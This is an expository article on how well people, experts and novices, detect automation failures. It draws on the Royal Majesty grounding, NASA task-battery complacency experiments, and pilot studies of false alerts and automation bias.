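# Expertise and the detection of automation failures

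## Automation failures and what it takes to notice one

Automation takes over work that people once did, such as steering a ship, watching an engine or marking suspicious spots on an X-ray, but a person usually still has to notice when it goes wrong. Employers and regulators prefer to give that job to someone with long training in the work itself, because they expect a pilot to notice an autopilot's errors and a radiologist to notice a wrong automated reading. Researchers have tested this expectation on pilots, air traffic controllers, physicians and data analysts, and found that skilled people often notice more failures than beginners do but still miss many.

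On 10 June 1995, in clear weather and a calm sea, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed two small codes, SOL and DR, on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge console. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions as though they still came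 from satellites. For more than 34 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship westward while the map on the bridge showed it on course.

The ship's officers were experienced. The master had spent 32 years at sea and the chief officer about 24, and the second officer, who had the last watch, had held a licence for 11. In the two hours before the grounding, lookouts told the second officer about a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He also told the master that he had seen a channel buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's inaction, poor training by the cruise line and bad equipment design. An accident has no comparison group, so nobody can say whether a crew of beginners would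 have done worse. Answering that question requires experiments, which need more precise terms than "overreliance".

### Failures, complacency and bias

An automation failure occurs when an automated system gives a wrong output, or stays silent when it should have acted or warned. Both happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where the map showed a false position and there was no lasting alarm. A system can fail in this sense without anything being broken. The ship's receiver switched to dead reckoning as designed, and the failure was in what the bridge then displayed. Detection means noticing that the automation has failed, which a person shows by responding correctly or reporting the failure explicitly. By that standard, the crew detected the failure only after the ship ran aground, when the master had the instruments checked.

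Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. Nobody can watch a reliable system every second, and even a person who checks it as often as its record warrants will sometimes miss a brief failure. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only when there is also evidence about what the person looked at.

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. It leads to two sorts of mistake:

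- An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. A driver backs into a low post because the parking sensor stayed quiet.
- A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. A driver turns the wrong way into a one-way street because the satnav said to turn, though the sign is in plain view.

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made both kinds of error. They did not question the GPS because no alarm sounded, and they sailed by the position it gave them. Complacency concerns how closely people watch, and automation bias concerns what they base a decision on, but in practice the two are hard to distinguish. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treated them as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. They found that complacency appears when people have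 several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

### Three meanings of "experience"

Studies and job advertisements use "experience" for at least three things, and a person can have plenty of one and little of another.

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the task itself, such as flying or reading mammograms. The ship's officers had it.

Familiarity with the automation means experience of using the particular system, including experience of its failures. All the officers were on their first ship with an integrated bridge, which brings sensors, charts and steering together at one console, but their experience with it differed. The chief officer had stood watches on it for 30 of the previous 36 months, while the second officer had joined the company on 1 May and first stood a watch alone on 21 May, less than three weeks before the accident. The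 chief officer missed the failure too, and the NTSB's findings suggest how familiarity may even have worked against him. When the officers had met bad GPS data before, the map had usually jumped about and an alarm had gone off, so they had reason to expect the system to alert them to any fault. This time the alarm could not detect the failure, because it compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments and agreed almost perfectly. The officers knew what the codes SOL and DR meant and had seen them before, but testified that they did not see them on this voyage.

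AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and where they go wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it more loosely as the ability to use AI tools effectively and beneficially. They list teaching it among the proposed protections for human autonomy, whose usefulness they say varies with the task and the people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the EU's AI Act less demanding on AI literacy. Companies that supply or use AI must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. A radiologist who knows nothing about how a neural network learns may still see that it has marked a harmless shadow, an error that a programmer who knows exactly how the network learns could miss if they can't read the image.

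### Checking and recognising

To catch a wrong output, a person has to look at something that could expose the error and then recognize that the output is wrong. Either step can fail on its own.

Looking in this sense is called verification, which means finding the independent information needed to test an automated output before accepting it. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers plotted her position by hand on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver that also fed the electronic map. The chart and map would therefore agree even if the GPS position was wrong. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land, and it showed the true position when she grounded. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS stopped working and did not use it to test the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared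 the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error that had been growing for more than a day. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

People can fail to recognize an automation failure even when the evidence is in front of them. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. He had checked a source other than the GPS, but by coincidence the radar seemed to confirm the GPS position. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he saw no need to pursue it. The second officer's failure to recognize the problem is clearer. He had the report of the high red lights, which stood on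 radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from them, but he did not conclude that the ship was in the wrong place.

Expertise might help people interpret signs of an automation failure, but they have to receive those signs first. Knowing the coast, for example, helps a navigator interpret a red light only if the navigator hears about it. An experiment that records only the final decision cannot show whether people missed a sign or misinterpreted it, so the more informative experiments also record which gauges, images or documents people opened.

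### Scoring detection

Anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything, so a count of errors caught is a poor score. Researchers need two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the same person rejects. Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to study perception, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

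d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The formula assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the checker, that wrong outputs arouse more on average than correct ones, and that the checker rejects an output when suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′. When d′ is 0, the person cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones, however many of either they reject.

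Take two reviewers who each catch 80% of wrong outputs, and give each of them 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (H) | 80% | 80% |
| Correct outputs rejected (F) | 10% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1 | 0.84 − 0 ≈ 0.8 |
| Errors caught, of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct outputs thrown out, of 950 | 95 | 475 |

A study that reported only errors caught would rate A and B as equals, but B reaches 80% largely by being quick to reject any output. If B rejected only 10% of correct outputs, as A does, the same sensitivity would give a hit rate of about 33%.

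Even A's checking can create more errors than it corrects when failures are rare. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting an output means giving the opposite answer, so A would correct 40 errors, leave 10 and create 95 new ones. That makes 105 errors, compared with 50 for the automation alone. The checking may still be worthwhile if a missed failure does far more harm than a false alarm, as it would with a tumour or a ship heading for a shoal.

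Many experiments cannot produce a d′. If each pilot meets only one failure in an hour of simulated flight, researchers cannot compute a hit rate for each pilot, so they report the percentage of pilots who noticed the failure or how long they took to notice it. Adding more failures makes individual hit rates possible but changes the behaviour under study, because people tend to handle the first automation failure worse than later ones. This first-failure effect makes an average over many failures a doubtful guide to performance in a workplace where failures come once a year.

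A correct answer does not prove that a person noticed the automation's error. A physician who ignores the computer may reach the right diagnosis without noticing that the computer was wrong. Careful studies therefore also measure unaided performance, which is how accurately people do the task without the automated aid, and how far wrong advice lowers their accuracy below that level.

### Two claims about expertise

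One claim is that experts are better at detecting automation failures. This fits common sense, since experts know what a right answer looks like and where to look for signs of a wrong one, and the routine parts of the job probably take less of their attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey's main claim, however, was that complacency and automation bias occur in both naive and expert users. They added that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The evidence for the main claim comes from experiments in which pilots and non-pilots monitored the same automated gauges, and in which airline pilots faced a false engine-fire warning.

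People also over-rely on current AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they held favourable views of AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override an output. The European Union has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about instructions, making overseers aware of automation bias will not by itself prevent it.

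The two claims can both be true. A bias found in both experts and novices may be stronger in one group than in the other, and even if it is equally strong, experts can still perform much better. Suppose that experts get 90% of cases right unaided and 75% when the computer's advice is wrong, while novices fall from 60% to 45%. Wrong advice lowers each group's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but experts still score 30 points higher than novices. The 30-point gap is relevant to choosing who should oversee the system, while the 15-point drop is relevant to whether training protects against automation bias. The findings also depend heavily on how a study defines an expert, since years in the job, professional rank and measured skill do not always identify the same people.

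## Pilots and non-pilots monitoring the same automated gauges

The evidence that pilots grow complacent in much the same way as other people comes largely from one computer program, NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which imitates part of a pilot's workload on a desktop screen. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes the NASA program as "aviation-like" because its four tasks are simplified versions of cockpit jobs. People who have never flown can easily understand and perform them, so researchers can give pilots and non-pilots the same tasks and score them the same way. The drawback is that a pilot's knowledge of real aircraft helps very little with these tasks.

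### Three tasks at once

The complacency experiments used three of the four tasks, side by side on one monitor:

- In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- In the fuel task, the participant switches pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level. Flow rates vary, and now and then a pump stops working for a minute.
- In the engine-monitoring task, four gauges show temperatures and pressures, and their pointers normally waver around the middle of the scale. A malfunction occurs when a pointer begins to waver around some other point. An automated monitor is supposed to notice this and correct it.

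Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout and stepped in on the gauges only when the monitor failed. According to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, when the monitor detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer reset the pointer within four seconds. When the monitor missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant did not respond in time, the program corrected the fault and the malfunction counted as a miss. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments.

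These automation failures were all silences. The monitor gave no wrong advice, which is the failure that a different experiment put to airline pilots.

### Steady automation and changing automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used the battery to find out what makes people stop checking. The 1992 Navy report, apparently an early account of the same experiment, explains the reasoning. The psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. If so, imperfect automation should cause more complacency when its reliability is constant than when it varies.

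The researchers recruited 24 adults aged 19 to 43, none of them pilots. For some, the monitor caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and left the rest to the participant. For the others, the monitor alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

Everyone first practised the three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them that the gauges would be automated and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions, or twelve blocks in all.

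People whose monitor had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose monitor varied in reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the next eleven blocks. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the monitor off, so participants had to detect all 16 malfunctions themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

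The design addresses several other explanations for a gap of that size. The groups had spotted malfunctions about equally well when they did the task by hand. The number of failures was also the same on average, since the alternating monitor left 2 failures to catch and then 7, while the constant monitors left 2 for some people and 7 for others. The alert group did not do worse on the other tasks either, as the groups did not differ significantly on tracking or fuel.

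That last result suggests that "complacency" is a fair word, even though people told to concentrate on two of their three tasks might reasonably neglect the third. The people with changing automation caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on the other tasks, so the people with constant automation could probably have done so too. They also seem not to have adjusted to how unreliable their automation was. Those who faced 7 failures per block did not catch a significantly different share from those who faced 2, although more frequent failures ought to justify more frequent checks. This evidence is weaker because the twenty-four people were split over four schedules, and a comparison between groups of about six can easily miss a real difference. A 2005 experiment by Singh and other colleagues did find that the level of reliability affected detection.

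The ten-second limit matters too. Suppose that a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals of T seconds, where T is at least 10, and recognises every shifted pointer they see. Failures start at random moments, so the chance of catching one is

P = 10 / T

A person who catches 33% of failures would be looking at the gauges about once every 30 seconds, and a person who catches 82% about once every 12 seconds. These intervals are rough, because real glances are less regular and people overlook things. Still, a person could look at the gauges twice a minute and get the score that the researchers called complacent.

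The difference is substantial for the system as a whole. The better monitor catches 87.5% of malfunctions. If the person working with it catches a third of the rest, about 8 malfunctions in 100 go undetected, compared with about 2 in 100 if the person catches 82% of the rest.

### When the gauges are the only task

Parasuraman and colleagues ran a second experiment in 1993 with 16 people whose only task was to watch the gauges. The participants caught nearly all the failures, whether the monitor's reliability was constant or variable. People without flight training could therefore recognise a shifted pointer. Other work competing for their attention lowered detection, so the battery mainly tests whether people check the gauges rather than whether they can recognise a failure.

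One possible cause was the screen layout, since people may neglect a display at the edge. Singh, Molloy, Parasuraman and Westerman (1994) tested this and found that the position of the gauges made no difference. They attributed the problem to attention, which raises the possibility that people look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Eye-tracking studies later tested this possibility directly.

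In all these experiments the automation failed every few minutes. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made it fail only once, which is closer to real work. When participants also had the other tasks to do, about half of them caught the failure. This share of participants can't be compared directly with the 33% and 82%, which are shares of failures.

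### How pilots compared

Singh, Molloy and colleagues (1998), in *Cognitive ergonomics of cockpit automation*, gave the battery to non-pilots and to pilots who averaged about 440 flight hours. The pilots detected more of the automation failures, but both groups showed complacency.

How much better the pilots were is harder to establish. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) reviewed this line of research, in which the first author had taken part from the start, in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*. They wrote that pilots in a 1993 study had experienced "similar" complacency, though pilots can be just as complacent as non-pilots and still detect more failures. They illustrated the comparison with a chart, but their text has no percentages and no significance test for the difference between the groups. The 1998 study clearly shows that pilots did better, but the 2008 review gives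 no basis for estimating by how much.

*The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) reports similar results. It again compared experts and novices on the battery, with the engine gauges automated and the other tasks manual. The experts did better on the gauges at every level of reliability, without doing worse on tracking or fuel. When the automation was highly reliable, however, they may have maintained their performance through extra mental effort. If so, the advantage is less dependable than it looks, because extra effort is easier to sustain for an experimental session than for a ten-hour flight.

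Neither comparison shows that flight training produced the advantage, because nobody was randomly assigned to become a pilot. People who can manage several tasks at once may be more likely to take up flying and to stay with it, in which case they would have done better on the battery even before their first lesson.

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military, and who in this study were also qualified to fly by instruments alone. The pilots used a realistic engine-alerting display instead of four simple gauges, and they too showed complacency. This result helps answer the objection that complacency is a product of artificial displays. The study had no group of non-pilots, so it doesn't show whether pilots resist complacency better than other people.

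Pilots' opinions of automation may do little to identify those who will over-rely on it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty military aviators do the battery with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable and that they could switch on when they liked. Aviators who reported more trust in automation did not use it measurably more. Their workload and the type of task predicted their use of automation better. They were more likely to automate tracking and fuel management on their own initiative than other tasks, and more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link with trust, and the researchers measured how much the aviators used the automation, not how many of its failures they caught.

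### An hour of practice

Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) found that longer practice did not reduce complacency. They gave people either 30 or 60 minutes of practice at doing all three tasks by hand before the automation took over the gauges. After either amount of practice, people with constant automation did worse than people with variable automation. The longer practice should have helped if non-pilots miss failures because the tasks are new to them and take all their attention.

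Singh and colleagues also described three follow-up experiments from 2005. The first again varied the amount of manual practice. People with more practice caught somewhat more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant, and detection fell over the sessions. The researchers found no effect on detection from varying training with the automation itself in the second experiment, or from telling people how well they were doing in the third.

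These results fit the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not cure complacency, but they cover only an hour at a computer task, far less experience than a career provides. An hour may be enough to learn how the joystick and pumps respond but too little to make the work so automatic that attention is free for the gauges. A non-significant difference in the expected direction, from a small experiment, also does not rule out a modest benefit.

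Ten minutes of manual work in the middle of a session improved detection, although an hour beforehand had not. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993) kept the automated monitor's reliability constant at 87.5% and, partway through, had some participants monitor the gauges manually for ten minutes. One group got this manual turn regardless of performance. In another, people got it only if they had caught fewer than 55% of failures over the first 40 minutes. A tone and a message warned them 30 seconds before the change. The groups had detected failures at about the same rate until then, and the manual turn improved detection after the automation resumed. It most likely helped by redirecting people's attention to the gauges, since they already knew how to read them.

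### From the battery to the cockpit

The 1998 comparison, often the first evidence researchers cite that experts are complacent too, supports that claim only for people with fairly limited expertise. The pilots averaged 440 hours, which is modest experience in aviation, where the United States normally requires 1,500 hours before a pilot can captain an airliner. Comparing these pilots with non-pilots might well understate the effect of twenty years in a cockpit.

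Total flight hours are a poor guide to performance on this task. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* describes a 2019 study by van Benthem and colleagues in which 51 pilots completed the battery. Neither their total flight hours nor their level of qualification correlated with their scores on any of its tasks. Pilots with more recent hours in command of an aircraft made fewer errors on the gauges when the difficulty was medium or high. Pilots who had held a licence for longer made more errors, which the researchers attributed to age. These correlations concern the monitoring task in general, not the detection of automation failures, but they suggest that 5,000-hour pilots would not necessarily outperform the 440-hour pilots on the battery, and that recent hours in command may matter more than total hours.

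A more basic difficulty is that the battery gives pilots no chance to use their knowledge of aircraft. Anyone can see that a pointer has moved off centre, as the near-perfect scores in the single-task experiment confirm. In an aircraft, the evidence of a fault is often ambiguous. A pilot may have to know that a certain engine pressure is too low for the current altitude and throttle setting, and years of training should help most with such judgements. Whatever advantage pilots showed on the battery presumably came from something more general, such as the habit of scanning instruments while doing other things. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that pilots' attention is subject to the same pressures as other people's, but they are a poor measure of how much expertise helps overall.

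The failure rates are also far higher than those of real systems. The better of the two monitors missed 2 malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, and the worse one missed 42 an hour, so nobody would certify either for an aircraft. Complacency is probably a bigger problem in real systems, because rarer failures give people less reason to check. Parasuraman and colleagues made this point in their 1992 report, suggesting that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99% or 100% reliable until then. The experiment with a single failure, which half the participants missed, supports their suggestion.

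Pilots may not keep their advantage when failures are rare. They should keep it if it comes from a habit of scanning the instruments. But if it comes from greater effort, as the 2026 comparison suggests for highly reliable automation, they may lose it after hours without a failure. No experiment on the battery has settled this, because the one with a single failure did not compare pilots with non-pilots.

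Full flight simulators give pilots the sounds, forces and motion that the battery lacks, and experiments in them show a more mixed effect of automation. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one problem, the left engine lost all its power over a minute. In the other, ice made the elevator less effective, so the nose slowly rose. No warning sounded for either. The autopilot worked correctly, but by holding the aircraft steady it hid part of the problem from the pilot.

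Every pilot eventually noticed every problem. They noticed the failing engine after about 20 seconds on average, with no significant difference between autopilot and manual flight. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 saw it first on the engine's pressure gauge, compared with 7 when flying by hand, which suggests that the autopilot had freed them to look at their instruments. The battery had the opposite effect, as automating the gauges led people to look at them too little. On the battery, however, people do the steering themselves while the automation monitors the gauges, whereas an autopilot takes over the steering.

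The ice was harder to notice because no instrument showed it. Pilots took about 78 seconds to notice it on autopilot and 70 when flying by hand, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). More worryingly, eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. The best clue was the control column, which moved forward as the autopilot countered the rising nose. Two of the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column noticed only at the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not. The pilots apparently chose where to keep their hands, so part of this difference may be because more watchful pilots kept theirs on the column.

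## Airline pilots and a false engine-fire warning

In the Task Battery experiments, the automated monitor failed only by staying silent, and participants could read the gauges without any knowledge of flying. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) gave professional pilots both silent failures and a false warning of an engine fire, an emergency that every airline pilot trains for. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. They missed 55% of the silent failures, and every pilot who received the false fire warning shut down a healthy engine.

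### The false alert

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Linda Skitka, one of the researchers, describes the set-up. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, including the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which shows engine readings and warnings. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, EICAS warned of a fire, but every other indicator contradicted it.

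Afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the rule that would have saved the engine, and had heard the list of indicators that day, but applied neither when the warning came.

A pilot could defend the shutdown on the ground that ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing one engine needlessly. Let p be the probability that the fire is real, L the harm from ignoring a real fire and S the harm from a needless shutdown. Shutting down causes less expected harm when

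p > S / (S + L)

If L is 99 times S, the pilot should shut down whenever the chance of a real fire exceeds 1%. But this calculation leaves out the option of spending a few seconds checking the other indicators first. Five normal readings would lower p a great deal, perhaps to below 1%. The pilots themselves later judged that shutting down on the message alone was the less safe course, which also counts against this defence.

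The simulator may have made the alert more believable than it would be on an ordinary flight. Airlines use simulators to rehearse emergencies, so pilots in one expect a fire or something like it, and a needless shutdown there does no harm. Aviation Today raises another possibility, that pilots who have not been following events closely will doubt themselves before they doubt the machine. Either might explain part of the result, but not why the pilots gave a different rule afterwards.

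*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates omission errors with a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift. The pilots in the experiment missed 55% of such silent failures, which is a poor record for professionals. But the experiment had no group flying without the automation, so it does not show how many of the same problems the pilots would have missed anyway.

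### Evidence that was never there

When the pilots described how they had decided to shut the engine down, about 67% remembered seeing at least one confirming sign of fire, although there had been none. Mosier and colleagues concluded that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they expected to be present.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the automation without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of that evidence and follows the automation anyway. The pilots' accounts cannot settle which occurred, because they were wrong about what the instruments had shown. A pilot who never looked at the other indicators might later have filled the gap with what a fire usually looks like, while one who did look might have misread a normal value as a bad one, having just been told that the engine was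 burning. The distinction affects the remedy, since weak bias calls for making pilots look at the indicators and strong bias calls for changing how they weigh what they see.

Accident investigators face the same difficulty. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* said he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C receiver, but his account is hard to reconcile with the ship's true position. He may have sincerely remembered a check that he expected himself to have made, though nobody can now test that.

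### Students with and without an aid

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 undergraduates that provided the missing comparison with people who had no automation. Skitka describes the design and results in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

The students used a NASA desktop program much like the Task Battery, with a similar tracking task. They also pressed one of two buttons whenever their symbol on a map passed a red or blue triangle, and other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but assured them that the gauges and map were always right. If the aid and a gauge disagreed, the correct response was to follow the gauge.

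Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 events, stayed silent for 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events for which it stayed silent, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same 6 events, or 3%. The researchers counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing, so pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing. This rule was lenient, but it applied to both groups. The events were easy to notice without the aid, yet students who relied on it missed many of them.

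Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Of the 39 students whose results Skitka reports, nine followed all six and one followed none.

The aid still improved their performance overall. Compared with the unaided group, students with the aid responded correctly to about 11.2 more of the 88 events on which it was right. They lost about 2.3 events to its silences and 3.9 to its wrong instructions:

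11.2 − 2.3 − 3.9 = 5.0

With the aid, students gave 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 without it. If they kept behaving this way as the aid grew less reliable, and its failures stayed evenly split between missing instructions and wrong ones, the benefit would vanish once it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for coloured triangles but not for engine fires.

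The students underrated the aid, at least by the end of the session. It announced 94% of the events it should have, but their average estimate was about 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one common explanation of automation bias as overtrust, meaning more trust in a system than its reliability warrants. These students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was, which fits better with the rival explanation that people use an aid to avoid the effort of checking.

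### Pilots against students

It is tempting to put the two experiments together and conclude that experienced pilots do worse than undergraduates.

| | Mosier and colleagues | Skitka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional pilots | Undergraduates |
| Task | Simulated airline flights | Tracking, map and gauge tasks on a desktop screen |
| Silent failures missed | 55% | 41% with the aid, 3% without |
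| False alerts or instructions followed | 100%, from one fire alert | 65%, from six wrong instructions each |
| What a false alert concerned | A possible engine fire | A gauge or a point on a map |

The figures do not support that conclusion, because the two groups did different tasks. The students had to notice a gauge in a red zone or two shapes touching, on a screen divided into four parts. An airline pilot has to notice a discrepancy among many displays while flying a route, and anyone would miss more of those. Students who had to find malfunctioning systems in a 747 cockpit might miss nearly all of them.

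The false alerts differed even more. A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, while a student who ignored a true instruction lost at most a point, so the pilots had a much stronger reason to act on an alert. The students' 65% is also an average over six wrong instructions, and students who caught one early had reason to distrust the rest, whereas the pilots' 100% comes from a single alert. The first-failure effect alone would therefore make the pilots look worse.

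The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that experience did not make the pilots immune, even though their training was more relevant to the fire alert than to a drifting pointer on the Task Battery.

### Checklists and ice

Comparing pilots with other pilots avoids these problems. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied an engine emergency in a simulator, with some pilots using paper checklists and others using electronic ones that sensed the state of the aircraft. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that the electronic checklist displayed incorrect advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots using the electronic checklist, 75% followed this advice, while 25% of those using paper made the same error.

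Trained pilots using the paper checklist sometimes shut down the wrong engine without any automated prompting, which the false-fire experiment could not show. The electronic checklist tripled the error rate among pilots facing the same emergency. By that measure, most of the errors in the electronic group came from the advice rather than the difficulty of the problem.

Advice can also do harm when pilots have little to check it against, as with ice on an aircraft. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that pilots usually judge ice by how thick it looks, but thickness is an unreliable guide to how the aircraft will handle, and changes in handling are hard to sense. The flight recorder of an airliner that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 stored 96 measurements, many of them relevant to the accident, but the crew had no analysis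 of them in flight. The engineers proposed a system that would calculate the ice's effect as it built up and tell the pilot.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested how pilots handle in-flight icing when an automated aid is sometimes wrong. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, one had a status display, which reports the condition of the aircraft, and one had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do about it. Correct information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid.

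Wrong information harmed pilots' performance most when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Commands may be more harmful because they let a pilot act without working out what to do. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to think about how to respond, and may notice in the process that the aircraft is not behaving as though it had ice there. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also treats interface design as a contributor to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots.

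The effect of familiarity bears more directly on expertise. The same pilots resisted wrong advice better in familiar icing than in unfamiliar icing, so differences between people who become experts and people who don't cannot explain the effect. This is some of the better evidence that domain knowledge protects people from wrong automated advice, although the knowledge was of a particular situation rather than general flying skill. The size of the effect remains uncertain because each group had only nine pilots and later research reproduced the study's findings only in part. Some of the harm from wrong advice may also not be automation bias in the strict sense, since a pilot with no good way to check the display is more misinformed than careless.

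### A second person and a warning

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment that tested this with 144 students. They all used the same desktop program, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

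The average was 1.85 omission errors out of 6, or 31%, and pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone. If two people each missed 31% of events and their lapses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). With 48 crews of each kind, the study would very probably have detected an improvement that large. The co-pilot's sums may explain part of why it did not appear. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the job. Two people who both wait for the same aid to alert them will tend to miss the same events, however hard each of them tries.

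The experiment also compared three sets of instructions. The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They told a third group to check and also taught it about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong directives, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made no difference.

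Explaining the error therefore worked better than ordering people to check, but students who had just heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published account. A wrong directive gives a trained person something to question. When the aid gives no warning, nothing prompts them to recall the training, so they would have to keep scanning throughout.

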